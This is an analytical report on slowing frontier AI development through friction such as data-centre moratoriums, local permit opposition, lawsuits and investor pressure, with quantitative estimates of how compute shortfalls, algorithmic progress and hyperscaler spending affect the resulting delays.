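# Slowing AI Development by Obstruction, Delay and Cost

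## What friction strategies are and where the idea came from

In the debate over how fast artificial intelligence should advance, friction means delay, cost or uncertainty that people impose on AI development through existing procedures, markets and social pressure, without changing the law. For example, neighbours object at a planning hearing, authors sue for copyright infringement, engineers resign, or pension funds sell their shares. If enough of this happens in the right places, the companies that build the most advanced systems finish later than they would have, or pay more to finish on time. Some of the people involved want that result, usually because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that society needs longer to prepare, but most act for other reasons.

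The alternative is a rule change, meaning a new statute, regulation or treaty that forbids AI development or attaches conditions to it. Friction is easier to start than a rule change, but also easier to escape. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre on farmland outside a town, and a resident contests the zoning permit. She doesn't need a majority in any legislature, because the hearing process already exists, and she can use it whether or not anyone on the board has an opinion about AI. But if she wins, she has stopped only one building on one plot, and the company can redesign it or take it to the next county. (Switching to another site, country, supplier or method is usually called displacement.) Supporters of a national law capping the computation a developer may use to train a single model may fail for years to pass it. Once in force, though, it binds every developer in the country,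 and none can escape it by moving to the next county.

### Moratoriums and governors' orders

Many real cases fall between the two. The most common is the moratorium, a temporary legal pause, usually on accepting or approving new applications. In Manatee County, Florida, commissioners voted on 8 October 2026 to stop taking applications for building permits, site plans, rezonings and similar approvals for data centres in the unincorporated parts of the county. Lane (2026), in *Manatee County passes moratorium on data centers*, reported that the pause lasts twelve months, that the board may extend it, and that staff will use the time to study water and electricity use, noise, setbacks and design. The moratorium is a new rule in form, since a public body made it and it binds everyone who might apply, but its effect is to make developers wait.

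Local governments have turned to temporary moratoria on data centres because a permanent ban would almost certainly fail as an illegal exclusion of a lawful land use, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Some states expressly authorise moratoria, while elsewhere councils have to rely on their general police powers, which some courts read more broadly than others. Denton, Texas, approved a 90-day pause (CBS News, *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*). Supervisors in Loudoun County, Virginia, where the industry says data centres brought in about $1.3 billion of tax revenue in 2026, chose ten months, though some developers with zoning applications already on file may still go ahead (FOX 5 DC, *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*). By August 2026 most states had at least one city or county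 with some kind of pause, and Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that officials mostly meant the pauses to last while they wrote development standards.

New York allows a cleaner comparison between a rule change and a pause, because its politicians produced both on the same subject within six weeks in the summer of 2026. On 4 June both houses of the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* explains that the bill would add a new article to the state's Environmental Conservation Law and halt certain permits for one year. The bill would change the rules if signed, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. Instead, on 14 July she issued an executive order telling the state's environmental department to hold back discretionary permits for data centres able to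 draw 50 megawatts or more until another agency finishes an environmental review. The bill's threshold was 20 megawatts.

Hochul expected the review to take about a year, but her order sets no deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. Applications that were complete before 14 July and projects that need only local approval proceed under the old rules, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) warns against reading the order as a blanket ban on building. Hochul used the department's existing discretion over permits to make applicants wait, without a new statute.

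Three weeks later, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas did something similar with the electricity grid, telling the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre seeking a connection. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), from the Office of the Texas Governor, states that no project may move forward until the audit is finished. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke traces the regulatory basis for this delay to a 2025 statute on very large electricity users, and expects the commission to ask the legislature for wider powers in 2027.

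It makes sense to judge all these cases by their effect. A pause works as friction, whatever its legal form, if it ends and the same companies may then build on stated conditions. A ban with no end date is a change in the rules rather than friction. An example is the outright ban on data-centre construction that Ohio's voters approved in November 2026, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

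### What developers need, and who can hold it up

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, needs chips, buildings, power, data, people and money. The chips supply compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run models. They sit in data centres, which need land, cooling and a grid connection. For a large site, the utility must study and approve the connection, a process called interconnection, and the queues are long. Texas Governor Greg Abbott's office said that requests to ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, totalled over 474 gigawatts (a gigawatt is one billion watts), more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Data centres accounted for about 90 percent of the new requests. Training also uses huge quantities of text, images and code, much of it other people's work. Researchers design the models, and investors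 and paying customers provide the money.

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute, in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, adds public opinion to the usual list of land, water, electricity, chips and network, and calls it a critical resource too. Friction strategies rest on much the same premise. A developer depends on people outside the company, and some of them can refuse, or at least take their time:

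- Over sites and power, residents, local boards and utilities contest or hold up permits, water supply and grid connections, which pushes back the date on which a data centre can start work.
- In the courts, authors, artists, neighbours and users sue over copyright, privacy, pollution or product safety, and the developer pays in legal fees, settlements and uncertainty about what it may do next.
- Publishers, artists and website owners can block the programs that collect training data, withhold their work or alter it, so that good data becomes scarcer and dearer.
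- Staff refuse certain projects, organise or resign, which costs the developer working time and makes it pay more to hire.
- Customers cancel contracts or boycott a product, and the developer has less revenue to spend on the next model.
- Investors sell, or demand conditions before they buy, which makes capital dearer.

Chips have no separate entry because so few people have a say in who gets them. A manufacturer could refuse to sell them, but a neighbour or a novelist has no chips to withhold.

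### From persuading researchers to opposing buildings

The idea of deliberately slowing AI by such means has a short written history, mostly on forums for people who worry that AI could cause human extinction. *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, posted on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer lc (2022), was an early statement of it. lc started from Israel's policy towards Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences but also works to delay the programme, and its strategists would consider delay worthwhile even if Iran may eventually get a bomb, because people go on living in each year without one. Many LessWrong readers believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, would be worse than an Iranian bomb, and many also doubted that anyone would learn to make it safe in time. lc asked why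 they nevertheless put so little effort into persuading researchers at leading laboratories such as DeepMind to stop, and had the impression that the subject was "quasi-taboo".

The analogy is awkward because Israel's methods have included sabotage, whereas lc proposed outreach and nonviolent resistance. lc's evidence for this approach was a single conversation in the online chat of EleutherAI, a non-profit collective that released large language models openly. For about an hour, lc politely argued to several members that their published research was shortening the time left. Some of them conceded part of the point. The group later moved towards safety research, as it had already said it might, and lc admitted to having no idea whether the conversation had helped in the long run.

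In the discussion below the post, lc conceded that delay by this route would probably stop working once few secrets remained and everyone knew that AGI was a matter of spending one to ten billion dollars. Persuading a few dozen gifted people makes sense if their ideas are scarce, but if money and machines are scarce instead, the strategy has to target those. Later versions moved in that direction.

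Katja Grace widened the subject that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), written for the research group AI Impacts. She agreed with lc about the taboo, and suspected that people flinched because the phrase "slow down AI" made them think of terrorism or a utopian world agreement. She listed ordinary actions instead. People can decline to advance AI themselves, and persuade researchers, funders and hardware makers to do the same, or use negotiation, payment or public reproof to stop those who don't agree. They can make risky work disreputable, help worried researchers act together, move money towards safer projects, and change how journals publish results. Her list also includes regulating chip production and trade, so it covers both friction and rule change. Grace uses "slowing AI" broadly, to mean a lower general speed, a shift of effort away from riskier kinds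 of work, or a halt to some kinds until there is good reason to think them safe.

Grace's most important argument for friction appears under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment", where she replied to the worry that ignorant regulators and an ill-informed public would aim at the wrong target. She argued that choosing the right target hardly matters if the goal is only to slow a broad field, because there are many more ways to make a thing work badly than to make it work well. For example, people who could not explain genetic engineering have held it back by disliking it. If she is right, people who have never thought about AGI can slow it too. She offered this as a tentative guess and did not test it, though she listed valuable technologies that caution had slowed. She also rejected the habit of treating any finite disincentive as negligible compared with the incentives to build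 AI. She said she could go either way on whether anyone should try to slow AI in the near term, but leaned towards yes.

Remmelt Ellen, who was in touch with artists, data workers and journalists already in conflict with AI companies, argued in 2023 that people worried about extinction should fund the enforcement of existing laws rather than hope for new ones in a year or two. Copyright and privacy law could restrict data; employment and whistleblowing law could protect workers; tort, false-advertising and product-safety law could limit harmful uses; and environmental law could apply to compute. Ellen's model was the Sierra Club, the American environmental group, which had sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. Ellen also thought lawsuits were harder to corrupt than legislation, because companies can lobby to weaken a bill but can only defend themselves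 against a lawsuit.

Readers objected that the plan was poorly targeted, because an AI system that runs on nuclear power is just as dangerous as one that runs on coal, and that a lost case can set a precedent that helps the companies. Ellen granted the second point. Another reader defended the plan with an analogy. An environmental group wants to stop a coal plant because of its carbon emissions, while furious locals want to stop it because it will spoil their view. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy only the locals. This reader thought the group should back them anyway, since new sites are hard to find and the locals are doing most of the work.

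Data centres became the explicit target in June 2024, when freedomandutility (2024), in *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool?*, asked the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone had studied using local "not in my back yard" (NIMBY) opposition to limit their number. The question drew two comments, and the first commenter called the idea rather silly because rich companies would simply pay more. Two years later, residents were opposing data centres on a large scale, though hardly any had got the idea from a forum.

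### Intended and incidental friction

Friction is deliberate when people mean to delay AI, and incidental when any delay is a side effect of pursuing something else. Judging by the reasons opponents give, opposition to data centres in the United States is mostly incidental. In April 2026, Gallup asked Americans to explain their view in their own words, and half of those against a data centre in their area mentioned its use of resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. Another common concern was pollution, including noise, which 16 percent mentioned. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* reports that, in the same poll, 22 percent mentioned quality of life and roughly 20 percent mentioned utility bills and the cost of living.

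The Talking Points Memo article presents its authors' own smaller survey of 1,000 adults in August, which found 65 percent opposed. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents named the environment, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility costs, while 13 percent expressed distrust of AI and its industry. That last group is not negligible, but distrusting AI is not the same as wanting to delay the next model. The respondent quoted on this point wanted better regulation and proof of safety before mass deployment.

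Other polls suggest that opposition to data centres is not only about local concerns. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people how far each of five factors, including "AI development", had shaped their judgment. Close to 80 percent of opponents, and a similar share of supporters, had considered all five. Some of that must come from the method, since people shown five reasonable factors will tend to give weight to each. Exit polls from the November elections are harder to dismiss. CBS News reported that most voters thought AI does more harm than good and that these voters opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. This correlation is weak evidence about motive, since someone who dislikes AI may simply be less willing to put up with noise from a data centre's cooling fans.

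Grace's argument holds on the day of a planning vote, when a permit refused over water counts the same as one refused over AI. The opponents' motive matters afterwards, because it determines what would end their opposition. Abbott's audit checks whether each developer pays its own way, supplies its own power and water, and limits its noise. A developer with enough money can satisfy the audit on all of these points. If it builds its own generators and a closed-loop cooling system, the resident who feared for her bills and her well may have no further complaint, and anyone relying on her to slow down AI would lose her support.

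## How a delayed data centre could slow AI progress

Suppose residents hold up a data centre's permit for six months. This will delay a new AI model only if four conditions hold. The building must open later than it otherwise would have, and the developer must be unable to find the same capacity elsewhere. The developer must also be so short of compute that the loss cuts into research and training, not just into services like the free version of its chatbot. Finally, progress must depend on compute, because otherwise researchers could make up for the loss with better methods. Even if the model isn't delayed, the residents may still have won something for their town.

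### Whether the permit sets the opening date

A project's critical path is the chain of steps that sets its finishing date. A delay anywhere else doesn't move that date. A developer might plan to get its permit in month 6. By month 18, it would finish the building and receive its transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. Installation and testing would take another three months, so the site would open in month 21. The table shows what happens if the transformers come nine months late and the permit is late as well.

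| Case | Permit | Building finished | Transformers arrive | Site opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on time | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 21 |
| Transformers nine months late | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 27 | Month 30 |
| Same, with permit six months late | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 27 | Month 30 |
| Same, with permit twelve months late | Month 18 | Month 30 | Month 27 | Month 33 |

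Because the transformers are late, a six-month permit delay does not postpone the data centre's opening. Without the permit delay, the finished building would have sat unused until they arrived. A twelve-month permit delay postpones the opening by only three months.

The example assumes that the developer ordered its transformers before it had the permit. If it waits for the permit, a six-month permit delay also delays the transformers by six months, and the data centre opens six months late. But ordering early is affordable. Wilkins (2026), in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, cites Bloomberg's reporting that batteries, transformers and circuit breakers make up less than 10 percent of a data centre's construction cost, although it can't open without them.

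Long waits for this equipment are common. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* cites a Wood Mackenzie survey that found an average wait of 128 weeks for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025. ColoradoBiz reports waits of more than 160 weeks by early 2026 for the transformers that connect power plants to the transmission network. Some orders arrive much sooner, depending on size and manufacturer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in 2025 that a data centre typically takes one to two years to build. A developer that orders its transformers on the day it applies for a permit may therefore be able to spend months in a dispute without opening any later. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* notes that off-grid plants use many of the same parts, so generating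 its own power would not free the developer from the wait.

Sometimes a delayed approval does delay the whole project. The Week's *Data centers* describes how state regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve Oracle's Project Jupiter. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside its control excuse it from its obligations. A site that depends on gas can't run without the pipeline, even if everything else is ready on time.

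More often, several problems delay a project at once. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, found that local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment were threatening even projects backed by large technology companies. This makes the effect of opposition hard to measure, because some contested projects that open late would have opened late without it.

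### Whether the developer ends up short of compute

A developer whose data centre is late can try to rent space in someone else's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models and the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. A rich developer can outbid the companies that run these. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre that its rival xAI had been using. If a developer replaces its late data centre this way, the world still has less compute than it would have had, but lower bidders have less to use instead of the developer.

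Developers may soon find much less computing power to rent. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total was roughly tripling. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the total and both kept growing fourfold a year, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen by around 30 percent that year. The same permit delay might therefore slow a leading developer more in 2029 than in 2026.

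Developers want more compute than they have. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the supply of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) likewise concluded that record spending was not buying enough compute to meet full demand. But these are mostly shortages of compute for serving customers, and a developer can tighten its usage limits to keep the next training run on schedule. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that developers could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share. A late data centre may therefore reduce a developer's sales well before it delays its next model.

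The effect of a delay also depends on whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer. If chips are scarcer, a developer with a late site can install its chips somewhere else, and the world's compute hardly changes. If powered buildings are scarcer, the chips go unused. In October 2026 The Week quoted a Bloomberg columnist who warned that AI companies could end up with more chips than they had room to run. A Wall Street Journal columnist quoted in the same article found it curious that the chipmakers had not warned of this themselves.

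### What a shortfall costs in months

Suppose capacity grows by a factor g each year and a share s of it is missing. The rest keeps growing at the same rate, and gets back to the level that the full capacity would have had after d years, when (1 − s) × g^d = 1. Solving for d gives the delay in years, with ln standing for the natural logarithm:

d = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln g

If capacity doubles every year and half of it is missing, the delay is one year, because one doubling makes up the loss. Faster growth makes up any shortfall sooner.

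Methods improve as well. Algorithmic efficiency means how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and effective compute is compute multiplied by that efficiency. If efficiency triples every year whatever happens to compute, ln g in the formula becomes ln g + ln 3, and the delays shrink:

| Missing share | Capacity doubles yearly | Capacity doubles, efficiency triples | Capacity quadruples yearly | Capacity quadruples, efficiency triples |
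|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.4 months | 0.2 months |
| 20% | 3.9 months | 1.5 months | 1.9 months | 1.1 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 4.6 months | 6 months | 3.3 months |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that growth continues at its old rate after the shortfall, that capability depends only on effective compute, and that nobody supplies the missing capacity. If the delayed data centre opens before the d years have passed, the delay ends when it opens.

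The length of the delay depends heavily on whether the lost compute is measured against one developer's supply or the world's. At the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's campus in Indiana gave Anthropic computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, perhaps half of its total. If that campus had never opened and Anthropic had found no substitute, the formula gives a delay of six months at fourfold annual growth. Worldwide compute was equal to about 16 million H100s, so the campus supplied only about 3 percent of it. At threefold annual growth, the world would make up that loss in about ten days. Losing one campus would therefore delay a developer by months only if the developer couldn't rent a replacement.

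Unlike a one-off loss, a lasting cut in growth causes a delay that lengthens every year. If capacity grows 1.8 times a year instead of doubling, the level due after three years arrives about 6.5 months late, and the level due after six years about 13 months late. If efficiency still triples every year, the first of these delays falls to about 2.2 months. Over a long enough period, even a small permanent cut in growth causes a longer delay than a one-off loss of a fifth of all capacity.

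Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of lead times suggests how delays could slow the growth of computing capacity. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather expand tenfold, see what the new models earn, and then decide whether to continue, so the time each step takes limits how fast capacity can grow. If capacity doubles every year, a tenfold step takes about 40 months. If permit disputes added seven months to every step, capacity would grow only about 1.8-fold a year. The disputes would have this effect only if they delayed so many sites that developers couldn't switch to faster ones. Epoch AI expected lead times to lengthen even without a campaign, because bigger expansions need new power plants and chip factories. It guessed that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

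Actual growth has mostly been faster than doubling each year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold, and that the world's total capacity in AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. There are hints of further slowing, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. At any of these rates, a one-time shortfall causes a shorter delay than the doubling columns suggest.

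Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to measure it directly: how much less compute developers need to match an older model, or how much more capable a model they can train with the same compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. Across that range, if capacity doubles yearly, a 20 percent shortfall could delay progress by about 0.6 to 2 months.

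### Whether better algorithms cancel the delay

In the columns where efficiency triples, algorithms are assumed to improve at the same pace however little compute researchers have. This is the most optimistic assumption for a developer with a late data centre. The usual objection is that researchers test ideas by training models with them, so they find fewer good ideas when they have less compute for experiments.

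Whitfill and colleagues built a model on this reply to forecast the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. The model assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, and that ideas may get harder to find as efficiency rises. After a period of adjustment, efficiency grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute, and halving compute growth halves growth in the time horizon. With human researchers added as a second input, growth in the time horizon still fell by about 45 percent. When they used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply slower growth from about 2028, agents that complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrived in 2033 instead of 2029.

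On their assumptions, better algorithms do not shorten the delay in the long run. Algorithmic efficiency eventually becomes proportional to experimental compute raised to some power r. If a share s of compute is missing from both training and experiments, effective compute falls to (1 − s)^(1 + r) of its planned level. If capacity grows by a factor of g each year, effective compute grows by a factor of g^(1 + r), so the exponent cancels and the delay is the same as with no algorithmic progress. With capacity doubling yearly, a 20 percent shortfall still causes a 3.9-month delay.

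The evidence supports only part of the model. Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share the same training methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line, with some levelling off at the top. This supports the link from training compute to capability, but it doesn't test the assumption that experimental compute is what limits the discovery of better algorithms. The researchers made that assumption partly to keep their model simple.

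*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that algorithms can substitute for compute. Earlier researchers had estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the missing gain appeared only when they varied the scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

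By one extrapolation, 88 percent of the reconstructed gains, measured logarithmically, came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, some of what looks like algorithmic progress is really due to growth in compute, and a developer with less compute also benefits less from its algorithms. But the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the figures for frontier systems are extrapolated from much smaller ones.

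*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), however, concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. It catalogues 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their inventors used. A quarter needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half could still have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A limit of eight H100 chips, far fewer than any planning dispute has left a frontier developer, would also have allowed about half.

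These estimates probably understate how much compute research needs, as Barnett acknowledges. They cover published experiments on ideas that worked, so they leave out failed attempts, most later testing at large scale and work that companies keep secret. Compute needs have also been rising, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that used more than a negligible amount.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett measured how much compute it takes to find an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the idea helps at different scales. The Transformer appears in both. Its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, yet its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. A developer with a late data centre can probably keep finding ideas like this one, but it will have to wait to get their full benefit. If the shortfall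 lasts only a few months, the columns with tripling efficiency are probably closer to the truth, because researchers can use ideas they already have. The longer estimated delays become more plausible as the shortage continues.

AI systems that do research themselves could change this balance. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether they could speed up progress without new hardware and finds the objection about scarce compute unconvincing, though it is a rough note with a caveat about its methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) frames the question in terms of complements, which are inputs that are of little use without each other. If automated researchers and experimental compute are strong complements, adding a million automated researchers achieves little without more compute for experiments. The researchers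 also need chips to run on, so a compute shortage could limit them as well as their experiments. Economists have no settled estimate of how strong these effects are, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop applying if software began to improve itself without more compute.

### Chips and ideas in storage

Another objection is that a pause in building only stores up progress for later. Suppose a government stopped all new data centres for a year in which capacity would otherwise have doubled, while chipmakers kept producing. If developers could plug in the stored chips on the day the pause ended, capacity would double overnight. Developers would have reached the capacity expected by mid-year six months late, but they would be back on schedule by the end of the year. The pause would give people no extra time to prepare for models due after it ended, and they would lose the chance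 to study the systems that would have come out during it.

A real rebound would be slower, at least after a pause in construction. Chips need powered buildings, which take time to build. Chipmakers might also cut production if customers had nowhere to put their orders, and stored chips lose value as better ones come out. If production stopped for the whole year and then resumed at its old growth rate, it would reach every later level a year late. Still, many chips are already waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Around 16 million would have been running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six.

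If new algorithmic ideas need large experiments, few would accumulate during a pause. If Barnett is right that many need only small ones, researchers would end the pause with a backlog. And if Gundlach and colleagues are also right that the best ideas help most at scale, that backlog would help most just when the stored chips came into use. Local permit disputes are less likely to cause such a jump, because they rarely stop all sites at once, and chips meant for one site can go to another. The objection applies most strongly to a complete halt with a known end date.

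### Money for other methods

Some people who fear AGI doubt that large language models will ever lead to it. They worry that obstructing data centres could backfire, because developers might start looking for a better method while they still have money. On this view, it would be safer to let developers keep spending on ever larger models until disappointed investors pull out.

This argument is speculative. A rival method would probably need many of the same chips and buildings, so a shortage would slow it too. The boom in language models also draws money and talented people into AI that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and the models can help with research into their own replacements, so it isn't clear that rival methods get less attention now than they would have without the boom.

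A more modest version of the worry has better support. Barnett thinks it plausible that strict limits on compute would push researchers towards innovations that need less of it. The resulting systems would be harder to obstruct, because their developers would not need a large site. In a report, Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, also expected that slower compute growth would lead researchers to more specialised systems such as AlphaFold. That system made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology without record amounts of compute. Many people who want to delay AGI would welcome a shift in funding from general-purpose models to biology. CSET judged that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for the slowdown in compute.

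Either kind of diversion requires a serious shortage. While the capacity sold each quarter still grows about 2.5 times a year, a developer missing 5 percent of its compute has little reason to give up its main line of research, because it can wait a few weeks or pay more to rent what it lacks.

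## Whether companies can pay their way past obstruction

The main objection to friction is that AI companies can afford it. An early version appeared in 2024, in the first reply to freedomandutility's question about using local opposition to limit data centres. The commenter compared the plan to using zoning law to make Elon Musk homeless. When planning rules keep housing scarce, rents rise and the poorest tenants leave first, while the rich pay more and stay. Opposition to data centres would likewise raise the price of sites, and AI companies would be the last buyers to drop out. Google could also build elsewhere if Silicon Valley became too expensive even for it, since location matters less to a data centre than to a household.

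If this is right, residents could win many of their disputes without slowing the leading developers, because the companies left without data centres would be those that could pay least. The commenter went too far in adding that almost any large building can serve as a data centre. A one-gigawatt site draws as much electricity as around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and very few buildings have a connection of that size. The argument about price doesn't depend on that claim, though.

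### What the largest companies spend

The richest buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies that build and run very large data centres. Four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated that this was 84 percent more than a year earlier, and that the four expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Their plans in January had totalled about $640 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company would spend even more in 2027, and added, "We can fund this plan."

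IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put AI's share of this money at roughly three-quarters, which would make about $550 billion in 2026. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* estimated earlier in the year that direct AI revenue covered roughly 15 percent of AI capex. The comparison is a little unfair, because a data centre built this year will earn money for years, and AI revenue is growing fast. Still, most of the money must come from older businesses, such as advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services, and from investors. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported in June that the same four companies and Oracle had already raised $255 billion that year by selling shares and bonds, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

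A hyperscaler can pay for lawyers, redesigns and better cooling with profits from its other businesses. A start-up that had to cover the same costs from AI revenue would be in a much weaker position.

### The cost of concessions and the cost of delay

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that a gigawatt of server capacity cost about $44 billion, including $30 billion for chips and other computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Many developers now also build their own power plants. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, found that the building and plant together commonly cost more than $20 million per megawatt, or $20 billion for a gigawatt. With $30 billion of hardware, a one-gigawatt campus that includes its own power plant costs about $50 billion.

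Suppose opponents win quieter cooling, a new layout and payments to the town, and these concessions raise the cost of the building and power plant by 20 percent. The developer pays $4 billion more, which adds 8 percent to the cost of the campus. If every AI project that the four hyperscalers are paying for in 2026 cost 8 percent more, they would pay about $44 billion extra, a little over half of what they added to their spending plans between January and July.

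The cost of delay depends on what the campus would have earned, and estimates of this differ by a factor of ten. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that an AI cloud, a business that rents out computing power, earns $10–12 billion in revenue a year per gigawatt. OpenAI's whole business earned about as much per gigawatt in 2025, when it had 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion in revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*.

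Other estimates are much higher. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* reports that large blocks of capacity available at short notice rent for up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt. Holbrook and colleagues think a leading developer can earn $100 billion a year from a gigawatt by selling its models' output to other businesses. The table shows how long a delay would have to last for the deferred revenue to equal the $4 billion of concessions.

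| What the campus earns from | Revenue a year | Revenue deferred by one month's delay | Delay that defers $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI cloud | $12 billion | $1 billion | 4 months |
| Scarce capacity, rented at short notice | $50 billion | $4.2 billion | 1 month |
| Sales of model output | $100 billion | $8.3 billion | 2 weeks |

The $100 billion figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the industry, and is closer to a ceiling than an average. It applies only if the whole campus serves paying customers at current prices, but developers also need compute for research, training and free users.

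Delay can also cost a developer less than the revenue it defers. If the chips have already arrived, they lose value while they sit idle, and the developer permanently loses nearly all of that revenue. But if it hasn't bought the chips yet, it can defer most of its costs too. Epoch AI models the full annual cost of a one-gigawatt campus, including the cost of capital, at $8.5 billion. With annual revenue of $12 billion, the developer would then lose only about $300 million of profit for each month of delay. The delay would have to last more than a year to cost as much as the concessions. So paying to avoid delay makes sense mainly when compute is scarce or the developer has already bought its chips.

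Both conditions are common in 2026, and developers pay heavily to save time. An on-site power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt, whereas a developer willing to wait for the grid could once secure its place for a few million dollars. But an AI cloud earns $5 billion in five months, and a grid connection can take years. Holbrook and colleagues think it makes sense to pay twice as much for power that arrives sooner. They count firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site equipment for AI, though they expect only about 3 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity to run on such equipment by the end of 2026. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast that over half of the data centres added each year would use on-site power by 2028.

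### Moving, renting and racing

When a county refuses a data centre campus, the developer loses only the difference in value between its first choice of site and the next best one. If the next county has similar land and power, the developer may lose only a few months and the cost of some new drawings. The loss grows as more places refuse, because the remaining sites are worse and the towns that still want a data centre can ask for more in return.

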